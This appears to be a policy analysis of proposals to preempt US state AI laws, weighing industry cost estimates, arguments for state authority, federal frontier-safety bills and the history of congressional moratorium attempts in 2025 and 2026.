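According to NetChoice, Texas requires "commercially reasonable" age verification before someone can open a social media account. Maryland lets companies collect sensitive data only when it is "strictly necessary" to provide what the customer asked for. A company that uses a single sign-up page in both states may collect more than Maryland allows if it asks every user for an identity document, but it breaks the Texas law if it asks none of them.

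The company can obey both laws by checking only Texans. This takes two sign-up pages and a way to tell where users are, which is a real expense, especially for a small company. But the company can still comply, unlike a seller whose goods one law requires and another forbids.

The problem is harder to solve when both duties apply to the same user. NetChoice says the Texas law itself forbids collecting additional data that a company might need for the age check. If so, the conflict is within a single state's law, and a national law could easily contain the same mistake.

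Federal law already had a similar problem. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) bars companies from collecting personal information from children under 13 without a parent's consent. But a company may have to collect information to find out whether a user is under 13. Cooley's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy to Incentivize Use of Age Verification* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission's leadership acknowledged this tension.

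In February 2026 the commission announced that it would not bring COPPA cases over data that general-audience and mixed-audience services collect solely to determine age. To qualify, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, companies must use the data for nothing else, keep it secure, make sure their vendors protect it, give users clear notice and choose a reasonably accurate method. The policy does not change state privacy laws, but states could write the same exception into theirs. App-store age checks might also help. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Face Influx of Conflicting Age Verification Laws* describes a new group of bills under which app stores would send age signals to apps, so the apps might not need to see identity documents.

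Most of these laws regulate websites and social media, not AI specifically, and several preemption proposals would not override them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* says that Senator Ted Cruz's 2025 provision would not have affected state laws on privacy and child online safety that apply to all technologies. The White House also wants to preserve generally applicable child-protection laws. So the preemption the industry wants might not resolve its clearest example of a conflict.

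### What the cost estimates measure

Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that supports preemption, offer some of the most specific estimates of economic losses. They began with a Common Sense Institute study that projected Colorado's 2024 AI law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output by 2030. The Chamber then used an economic model to estimate the effects of applying Colorado's requirements nationwide. If the rules slowed small businesses' AI investment by 0.17%, the country could lose 92,000 jobs. If productivity fell by 1%, as the institute projected for Colorado, the loss could reach 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion by 2030.

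These are forecasts about a law that never took effect. They also do not measure the cost of a patchwork of state laws, because the Chamber modeled one strict law in force everywhere. A federal law with Colorado's requirements would have the same cost in the model. The Colorado and national figures are also hard to reconcile, because Colorado accounts for about 2% of the US economy but 13% of the projected national loss.

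State privacy laws should provide better evidence, since companies have dealt with differing versions for years. NetChoice counted more than 18 comprehensive state privacy laws in 2025 but gave no figure for the cost of complying with them. Crenshaw and Richards say that California's new rules on privacy, cybersecurity and automated decisions will cost a small business in the state nearly $16,000 a year. If correct, that is a serious burden for a small company, but it is the cost of following one state's rules rather than the added cost of following different rules in several states.

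The cost of a patchwork is the extra amount a company spends each time another state passes its own law. That amount could be small if the laws are similar, because the company could reuse most of its earlier work, or large if every state required a different kind of assessment. None of these estimates measures that extra cost, and all of them come from groups campaigning for preemption.

### The $600 billion estimate

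CCIA published its estimate in November 2025, when Congress was considering adding preemption to the annual defense bill. S&P Global (2025) reported it as the amount the federal government would save from a ten-year pause on state AI laws. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, produced the estimate, and CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

The smaller part of the estimate is $39 billion from cheaper federal contracts. Wagener calculated it in four steps:

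1. The government spends about $126 billion a year on professional services such as consulting and accounting, or about $1.3 trillion over ten years.
2. Workers who use AI are 15% more productive, according to CCIA's own research.
3. Uniform rules would increase AI use at these contractors by 20%, which would make them 3% more productive (15% × 20%).
4. Contractors would pass on the whole gain in lower prices, saving the government 3% of $1.3 trillion.

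Wagener offers no evidence for the 20% in the third step. The multiplication is also correct only if 20 more workers in every 100 start using AI. If 40 in 100 already use it, a 20% increase adds only eight. The productivity gain is then 1.2%, and the saving falls to about $16 billion.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener used a projection from Penn Wharton, a budget research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI would make the economy 1.5% larger by 2035. This comes to about $660 billion in that year. He assumed the gain would build gradually from 2026 and that the government would collect 17.3% of it in taxes.

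But Penn Wharton estimated the effect of AI, not of preemption. Wagener attributes the entire gain to preemption, which assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy while state AI laws remained in force. Elsewhere in the analysis, he says only that adoption would probably "slow significantly" without preemption. The extra revenue would be about $112 billion if a fifth of the gain depended on preemption, or $28 billion if a twentieth did.

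Wagener used the lowest of four forecasts of AI's effect on the economy, and a higher one would have produced a larger total. But none of the four isolates the cost of state laws. The calculation also leaves out any benefits the laws might have, such as preventing fraud or discrimination.

Six months earlier, Wagener had used the same approach in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) and arrived at less than half the total:

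| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Assumed increase in AI use | 20% | 20% |
| Saving on federal contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Assumed effect of AI on the economy | $120 billion a year | Rising to about $660 billion a year by 2035 |
| Extra tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | $269 billion | $600 billion |

The total more than doubled because Wagener changed his assumption about AI's effect on the economy, not because he learned more about state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) also points out that the $600 billion rests on CCIA's own assumptions. Preemption might still save the government money, but this calculation can't reliably show how much.

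### The burden on small firms

A legal review can cost a company with ten employees almost as much as one with ten thousand, so complying with the same rule takes a larger share of a small company's budget. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told senators in 2025 that differing state laws give "more power" to big companies that can afford to comply, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework*. Frazier adds that this advantage could slow innovation, because dominant companies have less reason to develop products that would disrupt their own business.

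This argument does not apply to the frontier laws, which fall almost entirely on very large companies. In a press release, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office praises the federal FRONTIER Act for covering only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models and sparing startups. The state laws already spare nearly all startups, since few can afford to train a model large enough to be covered.

Small firms have more to fear from laws on hiring tools, automated decisions and chatbots. In the Chamber's survey, 65% of small businesses were concerned about rising legal and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. A third said they would scale down their use of AI if faced with rules like those of Colorado and California. These answers reflect owners' expectations, and some owners may have overestimated what the laws require of them. Crenshaw and Richards warn that a local coffee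 shop would hesitate to use AI to expand across state lines. But California's privacy law applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, as NetChoice notes, and few coffee shops would reach them.

At least one small company has clearly left a state because of its law. In August 2025 the social network Bluesky blocked access from Mississippi, which required age checks for all users. Bluesky said the costs of these checks could "easily overwhelm smaller providers". NetChoice cites this as an effect of conflicting state requirements, but Bluesky was objecting to the requirement itself, not to a difference between Mississippi and other states. If a national law had imposed the same requirement, Bluesky would have faced it in every state.

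The Bluesky case also undercuts NetChoice's claim that companies "simply cannot implement real-time geofencing" (treating users differently according to their location), because Bluesky had just blocked an entire state. NetChoice gives no example of a company withdrawing an AI product because of a state AI law.

### National security and classified information

State agencies are poorly placed to judge some catastrophic risks. To find out whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, an evaluator may need to check its answers against classified federal information. Federal officials can also see intelligence on foreign attackers and coordinate a national response.

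Some federal proposals would use these advantages. Under the FRONTIER Act, a cabinet secretary could restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The company could ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. A company that disobeyed the order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day. The three state frontier laws have no comparable emergency power.

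It makes sense for the federal government to have this power, but that is not a reason to cancel state rules. A federal official can restrict a dangerous model while its developer keeps sending incident reports to California. Preemption would be easier to justify if a state law interfered with federal action, for example by making a company publish details of a weakness that federal officials were still trying to fix. The current state laws avoid this by letting companies withhold sensitive information.

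Federal expertise also helps only if the government uses it. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the Trump administration spent months dismissing national-security concerns about AI while trying to preempt state safety laws. Its attitude changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026. Even the sponsors of the June draft wanted some protection against federal neglect. A question-and-answer document from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) says state attorneys general would share enforcement so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure".

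### Competition with China

The argument about China depends on the claims that state laws slow American AI and that the delay would put Americans in danger. Frazier concentrates on the second. China and Russia have built AI into their weapons, and the United States may need its own leading AI to detect cyberattacks and fake videos. Many people who support state regulation would agree with that.

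The first claim needs more evidence than its supporters have provided. Several of the groups in the Senate Commerce Committee's collection of endorsements warn about the race with China or American leadership in AI, but none names a model that a state law delayed. SB 53 had been in force for three months when Anthropic, a California company, announced Mythos. The law could have caused a small delay, but it clearly did not stop Anthropic from making a major advance. Some of its duties could even help against China, since large developers must explain how they protect their models from theft.

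State laws could slow the use of AI more than its development. A hospital or bank that has to assess every automated decision may adopt AI later than a foreign competitor, or not at all. Colorado's original law would have tested this, but it never took effect.

### A strong federal law or few rules anywhere

People with opposite aims use the patchwork argument, and some of them want few AI rules at any level. The Club for Growth, a conservative group, backed the 2025 moratorium because it did not want states like California and Colorado to "regulate AI to death". Cruz also wants to loosen federal rules and has proposed letting AI companies apply for two-year waivers from them. NetChoice supports a moratorium in the name of uniform standards, but it also says that age-verification requirements for lawful content are "inappropriate at any level of government", so a uniform national requirement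 would not satisfy it.

Others want a pause on state rules so that Congress has time to write a national law. In a Progressive Policy Institute paper, *The Case for a Targeted AI Moratorium*, Fung (2025) supports a three-year pause but considers ten years too long. The National Retail Federation also hoped that Congress would use a pause to set national standards. The risk is that a pause would remove state rules immediately and Congress might never pass federal rules to replace them.

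A third approach would replace state laws with stricter federal ones. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on a September draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Frontier developers would have one set of rules but could face more regulation than they do now.

People can support a strong federal law without supporting preemption. Bullock calls the June 2026 draft the best federal safety framework for frontier AI so far, but thinks its preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, told S&P Global that it agreed with the desire for a unified standard but that only Congress could enact one.

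Congress could also set a federal floor. On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a plan to turn the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause into one, so that more protective state laws would survive. If Congress matched the strongest state protections, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggests, states would have less reason to add their own. But they would still be free to do so, and companies could face new differences between state laws the following year. Schruers says that "preemption for its own sake" is not the goal. A strict federal ceiling would more reliably provide the harmonized standard CCIA wants than a floor would, but it would cost CCIA's members more than the light rules many supporters of preemption have in mind.

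## The case for leaving states free to legislate

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so blocking state laws now would remove most of the AI rules Americans have without replacing them. People in both parties give this as a main reason for leaving states free to legislate. They also argue that states can try different rules and correct mistakes faster than Congress, that state officials are closer to the people AI harms, and that state laws give Congress models to copy and a reason to bargain. The history of federal privacy law supports the first argument well. There is much less evidence that states learn from their experiments, because few of the main state AI laws have been in force for even a year.

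### Who makes the case

In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states asked Congress to reject the three-year preemption in the draft Great American AI Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, published their letter. Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the effort (MacKenzie, *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*). StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal* reported that more than 260 legislators had signed a similar letter in 2025 against the ten-year moratorium, and that 51 people signed both letters.

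The 203 signers are a small, self-selected share of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators, and 28 of them came from Vermont. But ten came from South Dakota and five each from Idaho and West Virginia, all heavily Republican states.

Conservatives who defend state authority tend to distrust large technology companies and worry about children. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, cosponsored a five-year compromise version of the 2025 moratorium and then turned against it. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) quotes her warning that it could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Blackburn wanted Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law before preempting state laws, but she did not object to preemption itself.

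Alvarez, who writes for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, focuses more on discrimination, surveillance and prices set by algorithm. She also suspects that the largest companies want preemption because state scrutiny threatens their market dominance, not because they cannot afford to comply.

So the two camps agree that states should be free to legislate, but they would often write different laws. Letters from attorneys general suggest how far they agree. In November 2025, 36 state and territorial attorneys general opposed a federal moratorium, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*. In September 2026, 26 signed a letter opposing preemption but also asking for federal oversight of safety testing and international cooperation on the pace of AI development, according to the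 Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). Eleven states, including Idaho, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah, signed only the first letter. Perhaps their attorneys general found it easier to oppose a ban on state laws than to agree on what Washington should require.

### Congress's record on privacy

Privacy law is the main precedent for the worry that Congress would block the states and then do nothing. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act passed a House committee 53 to 2 in 2022 but never reached a floor vote. Its successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, stalled in 2024. California had passed its own privacy law in 2018, and by November 2025 twenty states had comprehensive ones. The National Association of Attorneys General says most of these let consumers opt out of high-risk automated decisions and require companies to assess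 the risks.

If Congress had frozen state privacy laws at the start of 2018 while it worked on a national one, people in those twenty states would still have had no comprehensive consumer privacy law in 2025. The precedent also weakens the argument that a pause on state laws would help Congress act. Before 2018 no state had a comprehensive consumer privacy law, and Congress did not pass one then either.

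Alvarez blames the technology industry for the deadlock. She says the companies that complain about a patchwork have often been the first to oppose federal privacy bills, even though those bills would have preempted some state laws. Her explanation is incomplete, because preemption also divided supporters of a privacy law. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a California Democrat, objected that the 2022 bill did not guarantee the protections Californians already had. A strong state law can therefore make a federal one harder to pass, because that state's members of Congress will defend it.

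Supporters of a national rule can also point out that leaving states free to legislate does not protect people in states that pass no law. Thirty states still had no comprehensive privacy law seven years after California's.

How large a gap preemption would leave depends on the proposal. The 2025 moratorium offered no federal protections in return. The 203 lawmakers wrote that the Great American AI Act would also override state laws on AI development without a federal framework to replace them. They were wrong about frontier safety, because the draft included federal rules on transparency, incident reports and audits. Their criticism is fairer for the other laws they listed, such as rules on training models with copyrighted work or on building AI that discriminates against workers and homebuyers.

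Most of these proposals would also leave older, general laws in force, including the ones California's suit against OpenAI relies on. But those laws do not require developers to publish a safety framework or to tell children that a chatbot is not human.

### Whether states learn from their experiments

Americans have called the states laboratories since 1932, when Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could try a new policy without risk to the rest of the country. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, made the same comparison on the December 2026 panel that Keith reported on, saying that states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on.

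The states have tried different approaches. Utah lets companies test AI products under relaxed rules while officials monitor the results, Texas punishes harmful intent, and Colorado at first required reasonable care. In spring 2026, Connecticut passed a broad AI law, SB 5. Broadband Breakfast reported that CCIA, a technology trade group, asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill, but he signed it.

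Frazier objects that these are not really experiments. An experiment has a clear problem, a hypothesis that could turn out to be false, and a plan for collecting and analyzing data. Legislators seldom include any of this, he argues, and laws are hard to repeal once passed. He praises SB 53, California's frontier AI law, for requiring regular reviews of its definitions, but calls it an outlier.

The record so far mostly supports Frazier on evaluation. The best study of a local AI rule, which found audits from only 18 of 391 employers in New York City, came from outside researchers, not the city. Still, it shows that evaluation is possible when a law requires companies to publish information.

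Colorado's AI Act is the clearest case of a state correcting its own law. Legislators postponed the 2024 law and then replaced it. Governor Jared Polis signed the new version, which relies mainly on notice to consumers, on 14 May 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, complained that the rewrite dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

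Colorado changed course on its 2024 AI law within two years, which is fast for a legislature. But the law never took effect, so nobody could measure whether it reduced discrimination or what it cost employers. Legislators were responding to business opposition, forecasts and a lawsuit. The same is true of the wider retreat ABC News describes, in which governors vetoed or derailed broad AI bills they considered too onerous and lawmakers returned with narrower ones. States can evidently correct an AI law quickly, but so far they have done so in response to political pressure rather than evidence of how the laws worked.

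Congress does not do better on either count. The federal children's privacy law dates from 1998, and regulators did not announce a policy to ease its conflict with age checks until February 2026. Congress also turned a three-year ban on internet access taxes into a permanent one. If laws outlast the reasons for them, a mistake in a preemptive federal law would be worse than the same mistake in one state's law, because no state could demonstrate a better approach.

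Frazier's remedies do not depend on preemption. States could write measurable goals, data collection and expiration dates into their AI laws. The federal government could make some funding or technical help conditional on states doing so, and NIST, the federal standards institute, could collect and compare the results.

### Models for Congress, and a reason to bargain

State laws have served as models for Congress. New York amended its frontier law to match most of California's SB 53, and Illinois followed the same model. By June 2026, the Great American AI Act contained transparency provisions "lifted almost verbatim" from SB 53, according to Bullock.

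All of this happened before anyone could know how well SB 53 worked. New York adopted its amendments when the California law had been in force for less than three months, and the federal draft appeared after five months. Legislators copied a text that had survived negotiation with the industry, but that is little evidence that it improves safety.

Early experience with California's SB 53 exposed one weakness. Bullock writes that Elon Musk's xAI complies by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. The federal draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for such documents. If Congress keeps that power in a final law, it will improve on the state model.

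There is also fairly good evidence that state laws make the federal government bargain. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for passing three measures: the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on unauthorized digital copies of people, and federal age verification. The administration would have had less reason to offer these without state laws to block. But two days later there was still no agreement or bill text, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026), and free-speech groups objected to the proposed deal.

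Alvarez cites an older example from the 1990s, when courts reached conflicting decisions on whether online platforms were liable for what their users posted, and Congress settled the question with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The two best-known decisions both came from courts in New York, so the example is evidence that legal uncertainty can move Congress, but not that differing state statutes do. Congress also settled the conflict largely by protecting platforms from liability, so pressure from the states may produce a federal law that state legislators dislike.

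State AI laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones. Bullock worries that if Congress broadly preempts state laws in exchange for the best federal rules it can agree on now, the country may be stuck with those rules when more capable models require stricter ones. He cares more about the state laws that legislatures would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029 than about those already on the books.

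### Closeness to the people harmed

State lawmakers say they hear directly from parents whose children use chatbots, artists whose work AI companies have copied, and towns where companies want to build data centers. State legislators in both parties passed 14 companion-chatbot laws in the first half of 2026, while Congress passed none. State officials also investigate companies. A coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June, according to Tech Times, though a subpoena demands information and is not evidence that the company broke the law.

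A state's closeness to its residents is most useful when the harm is local and visible. A family's complaint may alert a state attorney general to a chatbot that encourages self-harm. Nobody will file a complaint about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and the victims could live anywhere. People in other states also bear some of the costs of one state's rules on AI training, as Frazier argues. Defenders of state laws can reply that the benefits cross state borders too, since anyone in the country can read the safety frameworks that California makes companies publish.

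Fiefia's proposal to leave child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and catastrophic risk to Washington follows from this difference. But his own Utah bill, which he withdrew in 2026 and plans to bring back, would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill is compatible with the proposal if states should cover catastrophic risk only until Congress does, and Fiefia says that states stepped in because Congress had not acted.

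His division would still leave disputes on both sides of the line. Under the White House framework, states should not penalize developers when other people use their models illegally, Biometric Update reported. A state could then punish a fraudster who cloned a voice but perhaps not the company that made the cloning tool. Child safety is also hard to separate from model development. Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026) argues that companies do most of their safety work during training and treat filters added later as a thin last defense. If so, a rule on how a chatbot behaves toward children may in practice govern how the company trains it.

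#### Technical staff

Even people who sympathize with the states doubt that states can oversee frontier developers. Utah's legislature meets in general session for only 45 days a year. Bullock's example is Illinois's audit law, which tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices but gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed rules. Companies choose and pay their own auditors, so he expects auditors to compete by being undemanding. The federal draft would have let a federal center license auditors, revoke their licenses and set minimum requirements for audits.

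Fiefia told the December panel that Utah lawmakers were also discussing whether to make audits mandatory and how to prevent conflicts of interest without expanding government. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, replied that legislators first have to define what an audit measures and suggested using existing international standards.

States can pool some of their expertise. Fiefia and Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, lead a national task force on state AI policy for younger lawmakers. He also presents it as an answer to the complaint that state laws form a patchwork, saying "that's why we're coming together" in an interview quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). But a task force can share draft bills more easily than it can supply engineers to test a model.

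The federal government has far more capacity than the states, but it does not always use it well. Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, questioned on the same panel whether existing agencies have the expertise and coordination to oversee AI. Bullock worries that the Commerce Department would not make the job a priority, because Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock sees this as a sign that Washington needs a proper statute. The episode is a good argument for federal legislation on frontier models, but Congress could pass that without preempting state laws on anything else.

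### Positions between preemption and state control

Many participants want a federal law that would leave the states some authority, and they disagree about how much.

#### A federal floor

In June 2026 more than 130 organizations sent Congress a letter asking it to "Set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it" (quoted in Consumer Federation of America, *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress*, 2026). Alvarez supports a floor, and Butler's position is close to that. Representative Lori Trahan's November plan for the FRONTIER Act would also keep state laws that are more protective in force.

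A federal floor is easy to apply when a rule has one dimension. For example, a 48-hour deadline for reporting incidents is stricter than a 72-hour one. But a state law that makes every adult prove their age protects children more and privacy less, and someone would have to decide whether it counts as "more protective". States could also keep adding requirements, which is the industry's main objection.

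Alvarez offers the Clean Air Act as a model, but for new cars that law is closer to a ceiling with one exception. Other states may not write their own emission standards, but California can ask for a federal waiver to set stricter ones, and other states can adopt California's. More than a dozen did, so carmakers faced two standards instead of fifty. A similar scheme for AI would limit the patchwork of state laws, but it would give one state unusual influence, which the federal government could take away. Federal backing for California's car rules had already ended when Alvarez wrote.

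#### Preemption limited to frontier safety

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. States would keep their general laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for minors and control of their own purchasing.

Rep. Lori Trahan's office, in its *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), described this as matching preemption to the functions the federal law takes over. Three Republicans (Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin) and three Democrats (Trahan, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam) sponsored the bill, according to Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

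Bullock calls this kind of trade "a very reasonable compromise", provided that Congress replaces every state rule it preempts with a strong federal rule on the same subject. The consumer group Public Knowledge endorsed the bill after the sponsors spent seven weeks narrowing the preemption in the earlier draft, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. The bill also divides the subject much as Fiefia does, but it would block the core of his Utah bill, and he objects to being shut out for three years.

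Frazier's model bill would restrict the states much more than the FRONTIER Act would. Its three-year ban would cover state rules on AI development and distribution generally, without setting federal safety duties in their place.

#### Federal rules that states enforce

The 26 attorneys general want full authority to enforce whatever protections Congress passes. The federal children's privacy law already lets state attorneys general sue companies that break its rules. Congress could combine state enforcement with minimum standards that states may exceed, as the attorneys general would prefer, or with a limit on how far state rules can go. The June 2026 draft would have given state attorneys general a share of enforcement while preempting state laws on AI development.

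One federal law enforced by the states is easier for companies to comply with than fifty state laws, although attorneys general could still interpret it differently. State enforcement also protects the public if a federal agency neglects its job. It would not help if the federal rules became outdated, because under a federal ceiling the states could enforce only what Congress had written.

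## Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws

Members of Congress have tried at least five times since May 2025 to override state AI laws, and none of the attempts has succeeded. The first would have blocked AI laws in every state for ten years without putting federal rules in their place, and the Senate rejected it 99–1. Later proposals would block fewer state laws and offer more federal regulation in return. These concessions have made some safety advocates less opposed to preemption but have put off some of the companies that want it.

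| When | Proposal | Offered in return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ten-year ban in the House budget bill | Nothing | House passed it |
| June 2025 | Ten-year ban as a condition of federal money (Cruz) | Shares of a $500 million fund | Gave way to a compromise |
| June 2025 | Five-year version (Blackburn and Cruz) | The same fund, plus exemptions for some state laws | Senate removed the ban, 99–1 |
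| Nov 2025 | Ban in the annual defense bill (Scalise) | Nothing announced | Leaders left it out |
| Mar 2026 | Draft national framework (Blackburn) | Federal rules on consumer safety, children, platforms and intellectual property | No vote |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft (Obernolte and Trahan) | Federal audits, incident reports and penalties | Sponsors rewrote it |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Similar federal duties, with narrower preemption | No vote; Trahan now proposes a floor |
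| Sept 2026 | Senate talks (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | A duty of care and a federal power to block models | Talks stalled |

### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax-and-spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, by 215 votes to 214. One provision banned states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the package, said afterwards that she had not known about the ban and would have voted no because of it. A no vote from her would have defeated the bill.

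Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans held only 53 seats, so they were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass with a simple majority. A provision in a reconciliation bill must directly affect the federal budget, according to the Texas Tribune. A plain ban on state laws changes neither taxes nor spending, so the Senate could not copy the House text unchanged.

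Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, got around this by making the ban a condition of funding. States could draw on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if they agreed not to regulate AI for ten years.

Senators then disagreed about how much a state would lose by refusing. Cruz said the condition applied only to the new $500 million. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, said it also covered all of BEAD, the $42 billion federal broadband grant program. *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old*, a committee statement from Cantwell's side, says the bill would hold that money "hostage". Divided evenly among the 50 states, $500 million is $10 million each, which a large state could easily turn down, while $42 billion is $840 million each.

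Cantwell's staff also described how the condition could extend from the small fund to the large one. The Commerce Department has to approve each state's broadband plan, and Secretary Howard Lutnick had revoked its earlier approvals for spending on anything other than building networks. They said Lutnick could then reject a state's plan unless the state also took a share of the new money and accepted the ban attached to it. This was an opponent's reading of the bill, but governors counting on broadband grants could not rule it out.

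### Who opposed it in 2025

Cantwell listed opponents who rarely agree on other issues, including 40 state attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers, the Teamsters union, the conservative Heritage Foundation, the National Association of Evangelicals and the country's insurance commissioners. Anthropic, one of the companies the ban would have freed from state rules, opposed it in a newspaper article. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, also asked congressional leaders to remove the ban.

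Some of the resistance came from Republican-run states. Texas Governor Greg Abbott had just signed the state's AI act, which the Tribune reported would probably have put Texas's share of the new fund at risk. State senator Angela Paxton, a Republican, called Cruz's provision "federal overreach" and said it would keep Texas from enforcing its protections against AI-generated child pornography. John Cornyn, the state's other US senator, was also concerned about the effect on the Texas law but was reluctant to have Congress regulate AI.

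Both opponents and supporters of the moratorium paid for campaigns. The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit concerned with AI safety, opposed it and planned ads on Fox News streaming and Newsmax to remind conservative audiences that prominent conservatives, including Cruz, had warned about AI "going rogue". The American Innovators Network, an industry group, sent emails, calls and texts supporting the moratorium, and the American Edge Project argued that a divided system would slow the country in its race with China.

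An amendment to remove the ban from the bill needed only a simple majority. The Tribune named four Republicans among the ban's firmest opponents: Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson. If all 47 Democrats joined them, the amendment would have 51 votes, just enough to pass.

### The five-year compromise and the 99–1 vote

The vote count gave Cruz a good reason to bargain with Blackburn. Without her, the ban's opponents would have had 50 votes, and an amendment fails on a tie, though other Republicans might still have joined them. At the end of June the two senators agreed on a shorter, five-year ban that exempted general state laws, including those on child safety and on the use of people's names, voices and likenesses. Blackburn had obvious reasons to defend Tennessee's law protecting musicians from voice cloning.

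The exemption protected a state law only if the law dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Cantwell argued in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* that states, school districts and parents would have to prove in court that their claims met this test. Social media companies already faced many lawsuits over harm to children, and each company could have argued that the suits against it placed too heavy a burden on its algorithms.

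Blackburn gave up on the deal within about a day, saying it could still let technology companies exploit children and artists. She then offered the amendment to remove the ban altogether. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 in the early hours of 1 July 2025. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep the ban.

The margin exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption. Once Blackburn had left the deal, supporters could see that they would probably lose and had little to gain from going on record for an unpopular moratorium. Cruz himself voted to remove it, yet the following year he and Majority Leader John Thune were working on another bill to override state laws. Republicans could also vote against the moratorium without endangering their tax cuts, because removing it left the rest of the budget package intact. The count from before the deal, which put opponents at or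 slightly above half of the Senate, is a better guide to senators' views.

A bare majority against the ban was still a serious defeat for a provision backed by the committee chairman and much of the technology industry. It failed in large part because it blocked state laws without offering any protection in exchange. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, complained that Congress would be doing nothing while stopping the states from doing anything. Cruz could not easily have added federal safety rules for AI companies, the concession most likely to win Democratic votes. He was using a budget procedure that let him pass the ban without those votes, but safety rules did not fit the procedure because they would have had little direct effect on the budget.

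### The defense bill of 2025

Republican leaders tried again that November with the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. Because the bill nearly always becomes law, members often attach unrelated measures to it. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said leaders were looking at adding a ban on enforcing state AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). The next day, Trump told Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill".

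Unlike the summer bill, the defense bill could have carried federal AI rules as well as a ban on state ones. But it needed 60 votes in the Senate, so a united Democratic minority could block it. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was already calling the proposal "a poison pill".

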